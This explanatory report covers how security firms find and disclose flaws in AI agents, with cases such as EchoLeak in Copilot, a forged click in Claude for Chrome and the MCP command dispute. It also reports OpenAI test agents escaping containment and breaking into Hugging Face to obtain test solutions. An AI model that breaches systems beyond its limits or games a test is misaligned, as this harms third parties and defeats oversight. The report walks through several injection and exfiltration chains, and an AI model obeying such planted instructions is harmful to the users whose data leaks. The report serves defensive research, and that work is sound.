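# How outside security firms find and disclose breaches in deployed AI agents

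## AI agents, the firms that test them, and one case from start to finish

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by operating other software. It can search a mailbox, open web pages, run code or place an order. Many agents also read material written by strangers, such as incoming email, and an attacker who hides instructions in that material can sometimes take control of the agent. Some private security firms look for such weaknesses in agents that other companies have deployed. They stage the attack themselves, normally on their own accounts, report it privately to the agent's maker, and publish their findings later. These publications have become frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

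### What an agent consists of

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, broadly defines one as a system that pursues a goal on a user's behalf using external tools. The language model at the centre can only take in text and produce more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input, beginning with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the input as text. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

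Tools are the functions through which the agent acts, such as searching a calendar or sending a message. Most tools need credentials, the logins or access tokens that let the agent act under the user's name. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the harness carries from one session to the next. Developers usually add guardrails, such as a classifier (a second model that screens incoming text for attacks) or a rule that the agent must ask before spending money.

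The harm a hijacking can do depends largely on these surrounding parts. The Forum notes that the same planted instruction may achieve little against an agent with few tools in a sealed-off environment, but could lead to data theft if the agent has wide access to files and stored credentials. Memory can prolong the damage, because a false note may steer the agent long after its source is gone. An ordinary email assistant has, by default, all three parts of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a channel for sending information out.

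### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, which the agent follows as an instruction. In a jailbreak, users try to make a model ignore its content rules, whereas in the attacks most relevant to agents, the user is the victim.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV and then appends the CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV ordering the system to approve it, the model receives both orders in the same stream of text. This attack, called prompt injection, looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the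 database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model can't separate them this way because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using.

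Developers wrap each passage in markers that show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give each source its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these markers. They trained simple classifiers on that activity, using identical passages in different markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation in which style and markers disagreed. Changing the markers made almost no difference for passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning, which the classifiers gave an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked everything as the user's text. Across 1,000 attempts to make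 an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Defences have improved all the same. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, let through 2.0% of attacks within 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate was zero in 129 browser scenarios. These are large gains, but they were measured on particular sets of attacks, and an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost does not need a high success rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics that nobody can prove sound. A developer can therefore often close the route an outside firm reports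 without removing the condition that made it possible. This is one reason developers and finders disagree about which of these reports describe a vulnerability.

### The parties and their incomes

In this report, the developer is the company that makes the agent and can change it, the deployer is the organisation that sets it up for its own staff or customers, and the user is the person the agent works for. Microsoft is the developer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, even though the underlying model came from OpenAI. A bank that turns on Copilot for its employees is a deployer, and it can adjust settings but cannot rewrite the product. Coordinating bodies can pass a report to a developer whom the finder cannot reach, and they help maintain shared public records of vulnerabilities. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)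 does both.

The outside firms earn money in different ways. Start-ups such as Aim Security, an Israeli company founded in 2022 with venture capital, sell protection for AI systems. When Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, it listed Aim's products as monitoring of employees' use of public AI services, a "firewall" that screens traffic to and from a customer's own agents, and scanning of AI systems under development (Cato Networks, 2025). Customers don't buy the attack research itself, but it informs and advertises the product, and Cato's announcement mentioned Aim's best-known discovery. The price was reportedly $350 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025).

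Larger security companies keep research teams for much the same purpose and fund them from existing sales. Cato, which sells networking and security as a cloud subscription, had more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue when it bought Aim. Aim's research department became Cato AI Labs, so the same team has worked under both arrangements.

Consultancies and specialist testers sell the testing itself. A developer or deployer pays, agrees the scope and usually controls publication. The testing of Claude Opus 4.8 for Anthropic comes close to this arrangement. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had professional attackers work on 129 web environments and used an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. In coding tasks, the tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on, and Anthropic published the results. Testers working this way have a reason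 to please the client, while start-ups that sell protective products benefit when people are alarmed.

### EchoLeak: what the finders saw

Aim's best-known discovery concerned Copilot. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports that more than 10,000 businesses had integrated the assistant by mid-2024. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailbox, files and chats and adding it to the model's input. Since anyone can email an employee, anyone could place text where Copilot might retrieve it.

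Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). They were looking for an equivalent of the "zero-click" attacks on mobile phones, which succeed without any action by the victim. By January 2025 they had found one, which they named EchoLeak.

The attack required only one email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence and got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the hidden instructions made it send the most sensitive information in its current input to an outside server, through a request that the employee's browser made automatically. The instructions could also make Copilot leave the email out of the sources it cited, so that the employee saw no sign of the attack. *Breaking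 down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, describes how the team developed the attack. In the first working version the victim had to click a link, and in a later one the victim had to accept an invitation to a website. The final version needed neither, because the team had found a Microsoft service that would relay the request past the browser's restrictions. The main chain combined three vulnerabilities, including a web-security gap unrelated to AI.

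Press accounts differ on what triggered the attack. Goldman's article describes Copilot scanning email in the background. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* is more exact, reporting that the attack began only when the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link, but did have to use Copilot in the normal way.

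Ravia said the attack could expose any data in Copilot's context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, shared files or Teams conversations, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker could not simply copy a company's whole archive. Deployers could do little to protect themselves. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

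### EchoLeak: from report to publication

Aim reported the chain in January 2025 to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the department that handles such reports. Microsoft tried a first fix in April. In May, according to Gruss, it discovered further security problems around the same vulnerability. It completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took about four months, and Aim published its research in the fifth. Gruss called the wait "on the (very) high side" and attributed it partly to the novelty of the problem, because it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim waited for the repair to be complete before publishing, whereas other firms set a deadline in advance.

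Microsoft had meanwhile reserved an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known vulnerability one identifier so that security teams and scanning tools can refer to it in the same way. Microsoft is one of the organisations authorised to issue these identifiers, so it catalogues vulnerabilities in its own products. The full entry, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the record on 11 June.

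A year earlier, the public might never have learned of a repair like this one. Cloud companies traditionally did not disclose vulnerabilities that they could fix without their customers' help. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. It cited new CVE programme rules, which encourage an entry when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or requires outsiders to act or assess their risk.

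On 11 June Microsoft also published an advisory, a developer's public notice of who is affected and what to do. Its text, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the vulnerability in one sentence as an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft added that it had fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users need take no action, and that the CVE was intended to provide further transparency. Aim's post of the same day set out every step of the attack, discussed how an attacker might have used it at scale, and recommended Aim's own guardrails as protection. Aim had also given Fortune the story in advance. Fortune's article is timestamped 8:00 a.m. New York time, and the CVE record followed at 9:22.

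The record holds two severity ratings, both based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a fixed set of judgements about an attack into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, "critical". Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds its own analysis to CVE records, rated it 7.5, "high". It is unusual in a dispute about severity for the developer to give its own product the worse rating. Both agreed that the attack worked over a network, was not complex, required no privileges or user interaction, and seriously endangered confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage reached beyond the component containing the flaw and that an attacker could alter some data, but the database's analysts accepted neither judgement. Under the CVSS formula, the first of these alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

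Aim presented EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post that borrows the title of Aim's account, placed it in a series of similar data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because the basic method was familiar and Aim's advance was to make it work without a click, against several layers of defence, in a product that large companies used every day.

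No evidence has emerged that EchoLeak harmed a customer. Microsoft marked the vulnerability as not exploited and told reporters that Aim's report had allowed it to act before customers were affected. Aim knew of no victims, and three days after publication CISA entered "none" under exploitation. These statements are not fully independent evidence. Microsoft was best placed to search for earlier attacks because Copilot runs on its servers, but it did not explain in its advisory how it searched. Ravia, for example, cites Microsoft's confirmation when answering readers who wonder whether they were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that the product was in real use. The only data theft on record is the demonstration by Aim's researchers.

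## What counts as a breach, and which flaws developers accept

Some would call the EchoLeak demonstration a breach and others a proof of concept. The label matters because the companies and agencies that receive reports sort them by type and reject some types.

### Flaw, vulnerability, incident and breach

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a common form for reporting problems in AI systems, which needed a vocabulary that safety engineers and security researchers could share. Their broadest term is *flaw*, which means a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve malice or have harmed anyone yet. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

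*Hazard* and *vulnerability* can both be defined as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. For agents, it is useful to reserve *vulnerability* for a flaw that an attacker could use. A hazard needs no attacker, as when an agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder. The term also suits a weakness that nobody can exploit until a second flaw appears.

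A *demonstrated breach* is a hijacking that testers carry out themselves, normally on their own accounts, to prove a vulnerability. In a *real breach*, an attacker makes an agent act, or give up data, against its owner's wishes. Both may use the same technique, even the same planted email, but they differ in whose data moves and who agreed to it. EchoLeak was a vulnerability and a demonstrated breach but, on the available evidence, never a real breach. Whether it was also an incident is less clear, because a demonstration violates a policy in the real world but harms nobody.

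A *jailbreak* counts as a flaw under the broad definition because it violates the developer's policy. It is not a breach of an agent in either sense, because the attacker is the user and no one else's data is at risk.

The definition of a flaw refers to implicit policies, which are expectations and can't be looked up the way explicit policies can. A developer and an outside firm can expect different things of the same product, so they may disagree about whether it has a flaw.

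The organisations that receive reports also disagree about what to accept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four accepted only vulnerabilities. These were OpenAI's security programme and the systems run by Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center (a long-standing intermediary at Carnegie Mellon University). Three accepted only incidents, including the CISA form that the team examined. The other five accepted more than one kind of report. A finding like EchoLeak would fit the first group, but a firm could submit it through an incident form only if the recipient counted a demonstration as an incident.

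### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension that lets its model Claude work in web pages where the user is already signed in. One of the four July 2026 attacks that Constantin counted involved this extension. The security firm Manifold Security had reported it on 21 May through Anthropic's bounty programme, according to TechRadar.

The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Of the nine tasks, three are practice exercises for new users, three work with the sites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or from a script, but the extension did not check the mark. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore fake the click and start a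 task. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version current in mid-July, went through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles and confirmed that the check was missing.

By default, Claude asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", Claude runs the task at once. Manifold gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

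Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, using a widely used list of risks for language-model applications, but the label fits poorly because the attacker plants no text and only picks one of nine prompts that Anthropic wrote. The flaw is an ordinary software error, a failure to check who is making the request. The attack works the same way whichever Claude model the user selects, so the falling success rates of injection against newer models don't apply to it. Manifold proposed a one-line fix. The flaw still matters for agents in particular, because it gives an extension with permission to access only claude.ai a route to the user's mailbox.

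In the demonstration The Hacker News describes, the extension accepted a forged click. That proves the vulnerability, but the demonstration did not include a complete theft of someone's mail.

Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel would start with every permission check off if its address contained a particular setting. This was a hazard in the sense above, because only the extension could build that address and an outsider would have to find another flaw first to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", arguing that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That classification is defensible, although Manifold could fairly answer that a small mistake elsewhere in a later version would turn the hazard into a serious vulnerability.

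Anthropic closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. In April another firm, LayerX, had found that a rival extension could give Claude any instruction, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. LayerX reported this on 27 April, and Anthropic replied a day later that the bug duplicated one it was already fixing, according to CyberScoop. The fix of 6 May, which LayerX called partial, limited outside callers to the nine tasks. Manifold's forged click exploited the access that remained.

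A developer can evidently agree that a report is correct and still close it. Anthropic told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix". But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report covering that fix as resolved before 9 June, and on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight releases. Nobody outside the company could tell whether "resolved" meant that a repair was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

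The flaw had no patch as of 14 July. In late August, Anthropic took the extension out of beta for all paying customers and advertised its defences against prompt injection (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 2026). Such defences look for hostile text, which a forged click does not contain. The same weak boundary appeared again in November. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension able to control claude.ai could make Claude's desktop program run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. The attack used Dispatch, a feature Anthropic was retiring. Weizman argued that removing it would not solve the problem, because other Claude features are also designed to let the web direct an agent on the user's machine.

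### An injection that works only some of the time

Most conventional software vulnerabilities work every time under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same planted email may hijack an agent in one session and fail in the next. This is still a vulnerability under Longpre and colleagues' definition, which requires only conditions that *may* lead to an incident and does not specify how often they must do so.

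OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The finder must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time.

An attacker can succeed with a rate far below OpenAI's threshold. Suppose a planted email succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends it to 20 people has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 50 successes. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether one attempt means one message or a whole batch, so a firm might argue that the batch of 20 meets the threshold.

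OpenAI gave no reason for the 50% threshold, but a high threshold makes sense for engineers who have to check a repair. If they change something and then repeat the 5% attack 20 times without success, they have learned little, because 20 failures in a row would occur 36% of the time even if the change had done nothing. With an attack that works half the time, five straight failures would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A reliable attack also takes fewer tries to confirm in the first place. The 50% rule is therefore a reasonable way to limit which attacks OpenAI spends resources examining, but it would be a bad test of whether users are in danger.

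### Hugging Face: the agent as intruder

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the campaign to an autonomous AI agent system whose operator and underlying model the company could not identify. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

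Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. It had been internally testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR, an AI research institute, later investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

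This was an incident by any definition. It was not a real breach of a deployed agent, because nobody had hijacked one. The agents were undergoing an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face's computer infrastructure. It was not a demonstrated breach either, because no tester had chosen Hugging Face as a target and the company had not agreed to be tested. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but an event can count as an incident without malice.

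Several flaws lay behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a test score, and OpenAI's containment failed to hold them. Hugging Face's data processing and a third-party program on OpenAI's network also had conventional vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported the flaw in that program to its maker, as an outside security firm would have done. Counts of "AI agent breaches" should keep this kind of case separate from EchoLeak, because better protection against planted instructions would not have helped Hugging Face.

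### By mechanism or by outcome

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two views of AI flaws that underlie many disagreements about scope. On the first view, AI flaws are a new kind of flaw because of how they arise. Programmers write the instructions in conventional software, whereas a model follows probabilistic rules learned from data. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, so on this view developers need new disclosure rules. On the second view, the mechanism matters less than whether a security property has failed. If a command leaks a customer's data, the developer has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model.

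The forged click supports the outcome view. The danger to the user's mail was the same however the flaw was classified, but a programme that accepted only recognised "AI attacks" might have sent Manifold's report elsewhere, and one that excluded them might have rejected it because of Manifold's label. The unreliable injection is harder to judge by outcome alone. A developer who treats it like a database error may try it once, see it fail and close the report, or may announce a fix after only lowering the success rate. Knowing the mechanism did little to help Hugging Face decide how serious the intrusion was, but OpenAI had to understand why its models behaved as they did so that it could prevent a repeat.

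The outcome is therefore a better guide than the mechanism to whether a developer should accept a report. Once the developer accepts it, the mechanism is more useful for deciding how to test and repair the flaw.

### What 264 developers put in their policies

Piao and colleagues studied which view developers follow in their published rules. They took 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. For each company, they searched for a disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt, a standard file for telling people how to report a website's vulnerabilities. They coded the policies by hand. To check the coding of passages about AI, two researchers independently labelled 100 of these passages and reached high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect).

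The team could not find a reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Model providers did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The team sorted the companies into three groups. Forty-six clarified how they treat AI flaws. Another 115 had some way to receive reports but had not updated their rules for AI. The remaining 103 were restrictive. Most of these had no reporting channel, and seven explicitly refused AI reports. The earliest AI clause in the sample dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme.

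Where policies did mention particular AI flaws, the researchers counted how often companies placed each kind in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
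| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of mentions and jailbreaking in 27%. Flaws that companies described by the security goal they violate, such as data access, were in scope in 91% of mentions. This pattern supports the outcome view, but the numbers are small, and the prompt injection figure would shift considerably if three or four companies changed their position.

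The study measures companies' stated policies, which can differ from how they handle reports. Cursor, the maker of a coding agent, did not mention AI in its policy, yet it had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The researchers also could not see the rules of invitation-only programmes. The figures are good evidence that an outside firm often cannot know in advance how a developer will treat its finding, but they do not show how many valid reports developers reject.

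These rules also don't match the harm that reaches the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents linked to companies in the sample, but only 5% of companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues caution that press coverage shapes the incident data. Even so, someone who finds an agent giving dangerous advice will have fewer places to report it than someone who finds it leaking files.

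### Current rules at Google and OpenAI

Google has moved from listing techniques towards listing results. Under an older version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. It also qualified if it reached a tool whose response was used to make decisions that directly affected victims. A jailbreak in the user's own session did not qualify.

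Google later set up a dedicated AI bug bounty programme that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. However, Google accepts attacks that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. This suggests that an injection alone earns nothing but qualifies if it has one of these results. For example, the finder has a case for a bounty if a planted email makes Google's assistant send out the user's files, but should use the product's feedback function if the email merely makes the assistant write nonsense.

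When Piao and colleagues collected their data, they recorded that OpenAI took reports of AI problems through a separate channel and paid nothing for them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 now rewards hijackings that meet the 50% threshold and other harmful actions by its agents, if the finder can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, though OpenAI invites researchers to private campaigns on particular risks, such as biological ones. It may also reward a flaw outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and discrete steps would fix it. The requirement for discrete steps favours findings like Manifold's, where the finder can point to a missing check, over reports of a general tendency of the model.

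### Why developers refuse reports

Seven companies in the study excluded flaws because they said the model was behaving as expected. The travel site Skyscanner, for example, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is a good reason when the user asked for the behaviour and bears the consequences. It is weaker when a third party benefits, because a function can work exactly as its designers intended and still let a stranger read someone's mail. Under its older rules, Google accepted reports of abuse risks that it described as inherent to product features. Piao's study takes its title from that description, which appears in the programme's introduction. Google explained that it often should not disable such a feature but does need to protect it against exploitation at scale.

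Lack of impact was a slightly more common reason, given by eight companies. Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Developers receive many reports of chatbots saying odd things and need some way to set these aside. But the impact of a flaw in an agent depends on the agent's accounts and tools, which vary by customer. Manifold's two severity scores for one missing check differ only because of a setting the user controls. Impact can also come from several flaws combined. EchoLeak's main chain joined three vulnerabilities, and a developer who judged each separately could have thought none was urgent.

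Five companies excluded flaws that nobody can reliably reproduce. Some reports of such flaws are mistaken, and a developer can't fix a flaw it is unable to observe. However, a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't real when the model's behaviour varies or the finder used a different configuration. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) describes researchers who hijacked three coding agents on GitHub's automation service and stole keys and access tokens. GitHub first told them that the flaw was a known issue which its staff "were unable to reproduce", and later paid them for it. It would be fairer for the finder to state how many attempts succeeded, and for the developer to make a similar number of attempts before closing the report.

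Two companies argued that they could not patch the problem. In the policy the researchers examined, OpenAI wrote that model security issues were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is true of prompt injection in general, as David C implied when he warned that it may never be completely fixed, but a developer may still be able to act on a particular report. Anthropic responded to ClaudeBleed without changing the model. Another extension had been able to trigger instructions containing any text, and Anthropic limited these to nine fixed prompts. Developers can also remove a tool, narrow a credential or require approval. A developer that says it cannot patch a flaw may mean the model or the whole product, so it is worth asking which.

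Sometimes the developer instead assigns responsibility to whoever set the agent up. A deployer who connects an agent to every file in the company, or a user who turns on "Act without asking", has taken on some of the risk. This argument holds only if the other party knows about the danger and has a practical way to reduce it. Copilot's customers met neither condition before EchoLeak became public. The same reasoning applies when one developer supplies components to another, where it led to the best-known dispute of 2026.

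### The Model Context Protocol dispute

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to data and tools. In one common arrangement, called STDIO, the agent's software runs a command from its configuration to start a small program, called an MCP server, on the same computer. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that Anthropic's official development kits would run whatever command they received. If the command did not start a working server, an error appeared, but only after the command had run.

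That becomes dangerous when outsiders can influence the configuration. OX Security found products that let them do so through a web interface, in some cases without logging in. In Windsurf, a programming tool with an AI assistant, a hostile web page could lead the assistant to change the configuration, and the tool then ran the new command without user approval. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX's report, describes successful tests on six live platforms and more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate of vulnerable installations, and OX counted about 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

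OX asked Anthropic several times to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or its development kits. One proposal was a list of permitted commands, which every product built on the kits would inherit. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft, whose products also use MCP, gave the same answer.

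Accounts of Anthropic's fuller answer conflict. According to OX, Anthropic called the design a secure default and said that developers who build on it are responsible for cleaning the input. The Register quotes the company as telling the researchers that "this design does not represent a secure default". One of these must be a misquotation or a slip, unless Anthropic changed its answer. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" was the only word the company had put on the record, which is little evidence of what Anthropic believed about the risk.

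There is nevertheless a serious technical case for its refusal. STDIO exists to launch programs, and a universal standard cannot predict which ones its users will need. According to VentureBeat, the strongest counter-argument is that filtering the commands would either break the connection or move the malicious part one layer down, into something the filter permits. OX's results lend this some support. One product it tested, Upsonic, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX bypassed it using the options that permitted programs accept. A list in Anthropic's kits might have failed in the same way, although OX also suggested stricter designs, such as running only what a fixed manifest declares.

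OX's case rests on what happened in the products built on the kits. Many developers had not used MCP safely, though SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation resisted the tests, which shows that a careful developer can. SecurityWeek also reports that the disclosures led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, whereas OX's list of ten affected products marks only three as patched. If each project must find and fix the same weakness separately, some will do so late or never. OX has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that detects the unsafe configurations, but anyone can check the patch status of the projects it named.

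By the definitions above, the protocol's behaviour is a hazard. When the owner of a computer writes the configuration, the owner wants the command to run. The hazard becomes a vulnerability in a product such as Windsurf, where a stranger's web page can supply the command. Anthropic could therefore reasonably deny that MCP itself contained a conventional vulnerability, but the makers of products like Windsurf had much less excuse for calling the result expected. That does not settle who should reduce the hazard. Anthropic's visible response was to update its security guidance, advising developers to use MCP adapters "with caution". A safer default in the official kits, with an explicit option to turn it off, would have kept the flexibility that the protocol's defenders value and protected projects whose developers never read the guidance.

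## How outside firms find flaws and attacks

The best-known findings about deployed agents, including EchoLeak, came from staged attacks on a single product. Firms also scan large numbers of components that agents rely on, and they search public marketplaces for add-ons that criminals have already planted. Academic groups use the same methods and often describe them in more detail, so some of the clearest examples come from universities.

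### Testing one agent

A tester starts by opening at least two accounts, one for a pretend victim who uses the agent and one for a pretend attacker. The tester fills the victim's account with invented material, such as fake bills, so there is something to steal without putting a real person's data at risk. The attacker's account can do only what a stranger could, which for an email assistant means sending the victim a message.

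The tester then lists everything the agent reads and everything it can do. An email assistant may read message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and its own stored notes, and may be able to search, send and delete. The list has to cover the whole product. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise testers of AI systems for concentrating on the model and neglecting the software, users and environment around it. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. Researchers at Oasis Security found that a malicious website could break into a running copy by brute-force guessing, according to IBM analysts Ristig and Hill (2026) in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*. Ristig and Hill classify this as prompt injection, but guessing attacks the agent's access controls, and a tester who only fed the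 model hostile text would have missed it.

Using the list, the tester looks for a path from something a stranger controls to something harmful. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a short one that the security firm BeyondTrust found in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a toolkit for building agents. One AgentCore function lets an agent add software libraries to its workspace. BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia saw that the function inserted the library's name into a system command, so a specially written name could add another command. If the customer had given the workspace a cloud role, the added command could also fetch the role's temporary credentials. Amazon tightened its check on names, but Garcia found another name that passed, and Amazon fixed the function again in July 2026.

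To test a path safely, the tester uses a harmless marker, such as a random code in a fake bill that the planted text instructs the agent to forward. The tester then checks whether the marker reached its destination, because the agent's own report is poor evidence. An assistant can report sending an email that it did not send, and the EchoLeak instructions could make Copilot leave the hostile email out of the sources it lists.

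Because a model's behavior varies from run to run, the tester repeats the attack and records both successes and failures. Each attempt uses a fresh session so that notes from an earlier one can't influence it. The test ends once the marker has moved. Going on to access a real customer's data would cause harm and add very little proof, even where the law permits it.

### What testers cannot see

An outside tester normally sees only the agent's inputs and their effects. The developer's logs would also show which passages reached the model, which tools it called and whether a filter intervened. Without those logs, it is hard to tell why an attack failed. The agent may have detected the attack, or it may never have retrieved the email containing it. Testers also can't tell whether someone else has already used the same vulnerability against real customers.

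Testers who can't see an agent's internals can infer them from many small experiments, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot for three months. If the software is open source, testers can instead run their own copy and watch which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much inside access helps a program that tests the tools agents call. In one run, the program, also called ToFu, reported 169 possible bugs in tools written in Python when it could observe their file, process and network operations. When it could use only inputs and results, it reported 107, more than a third fewer. The researchers had not checked these candidates by hand, so the true gap is uncertain.

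### The study of 63 email agents

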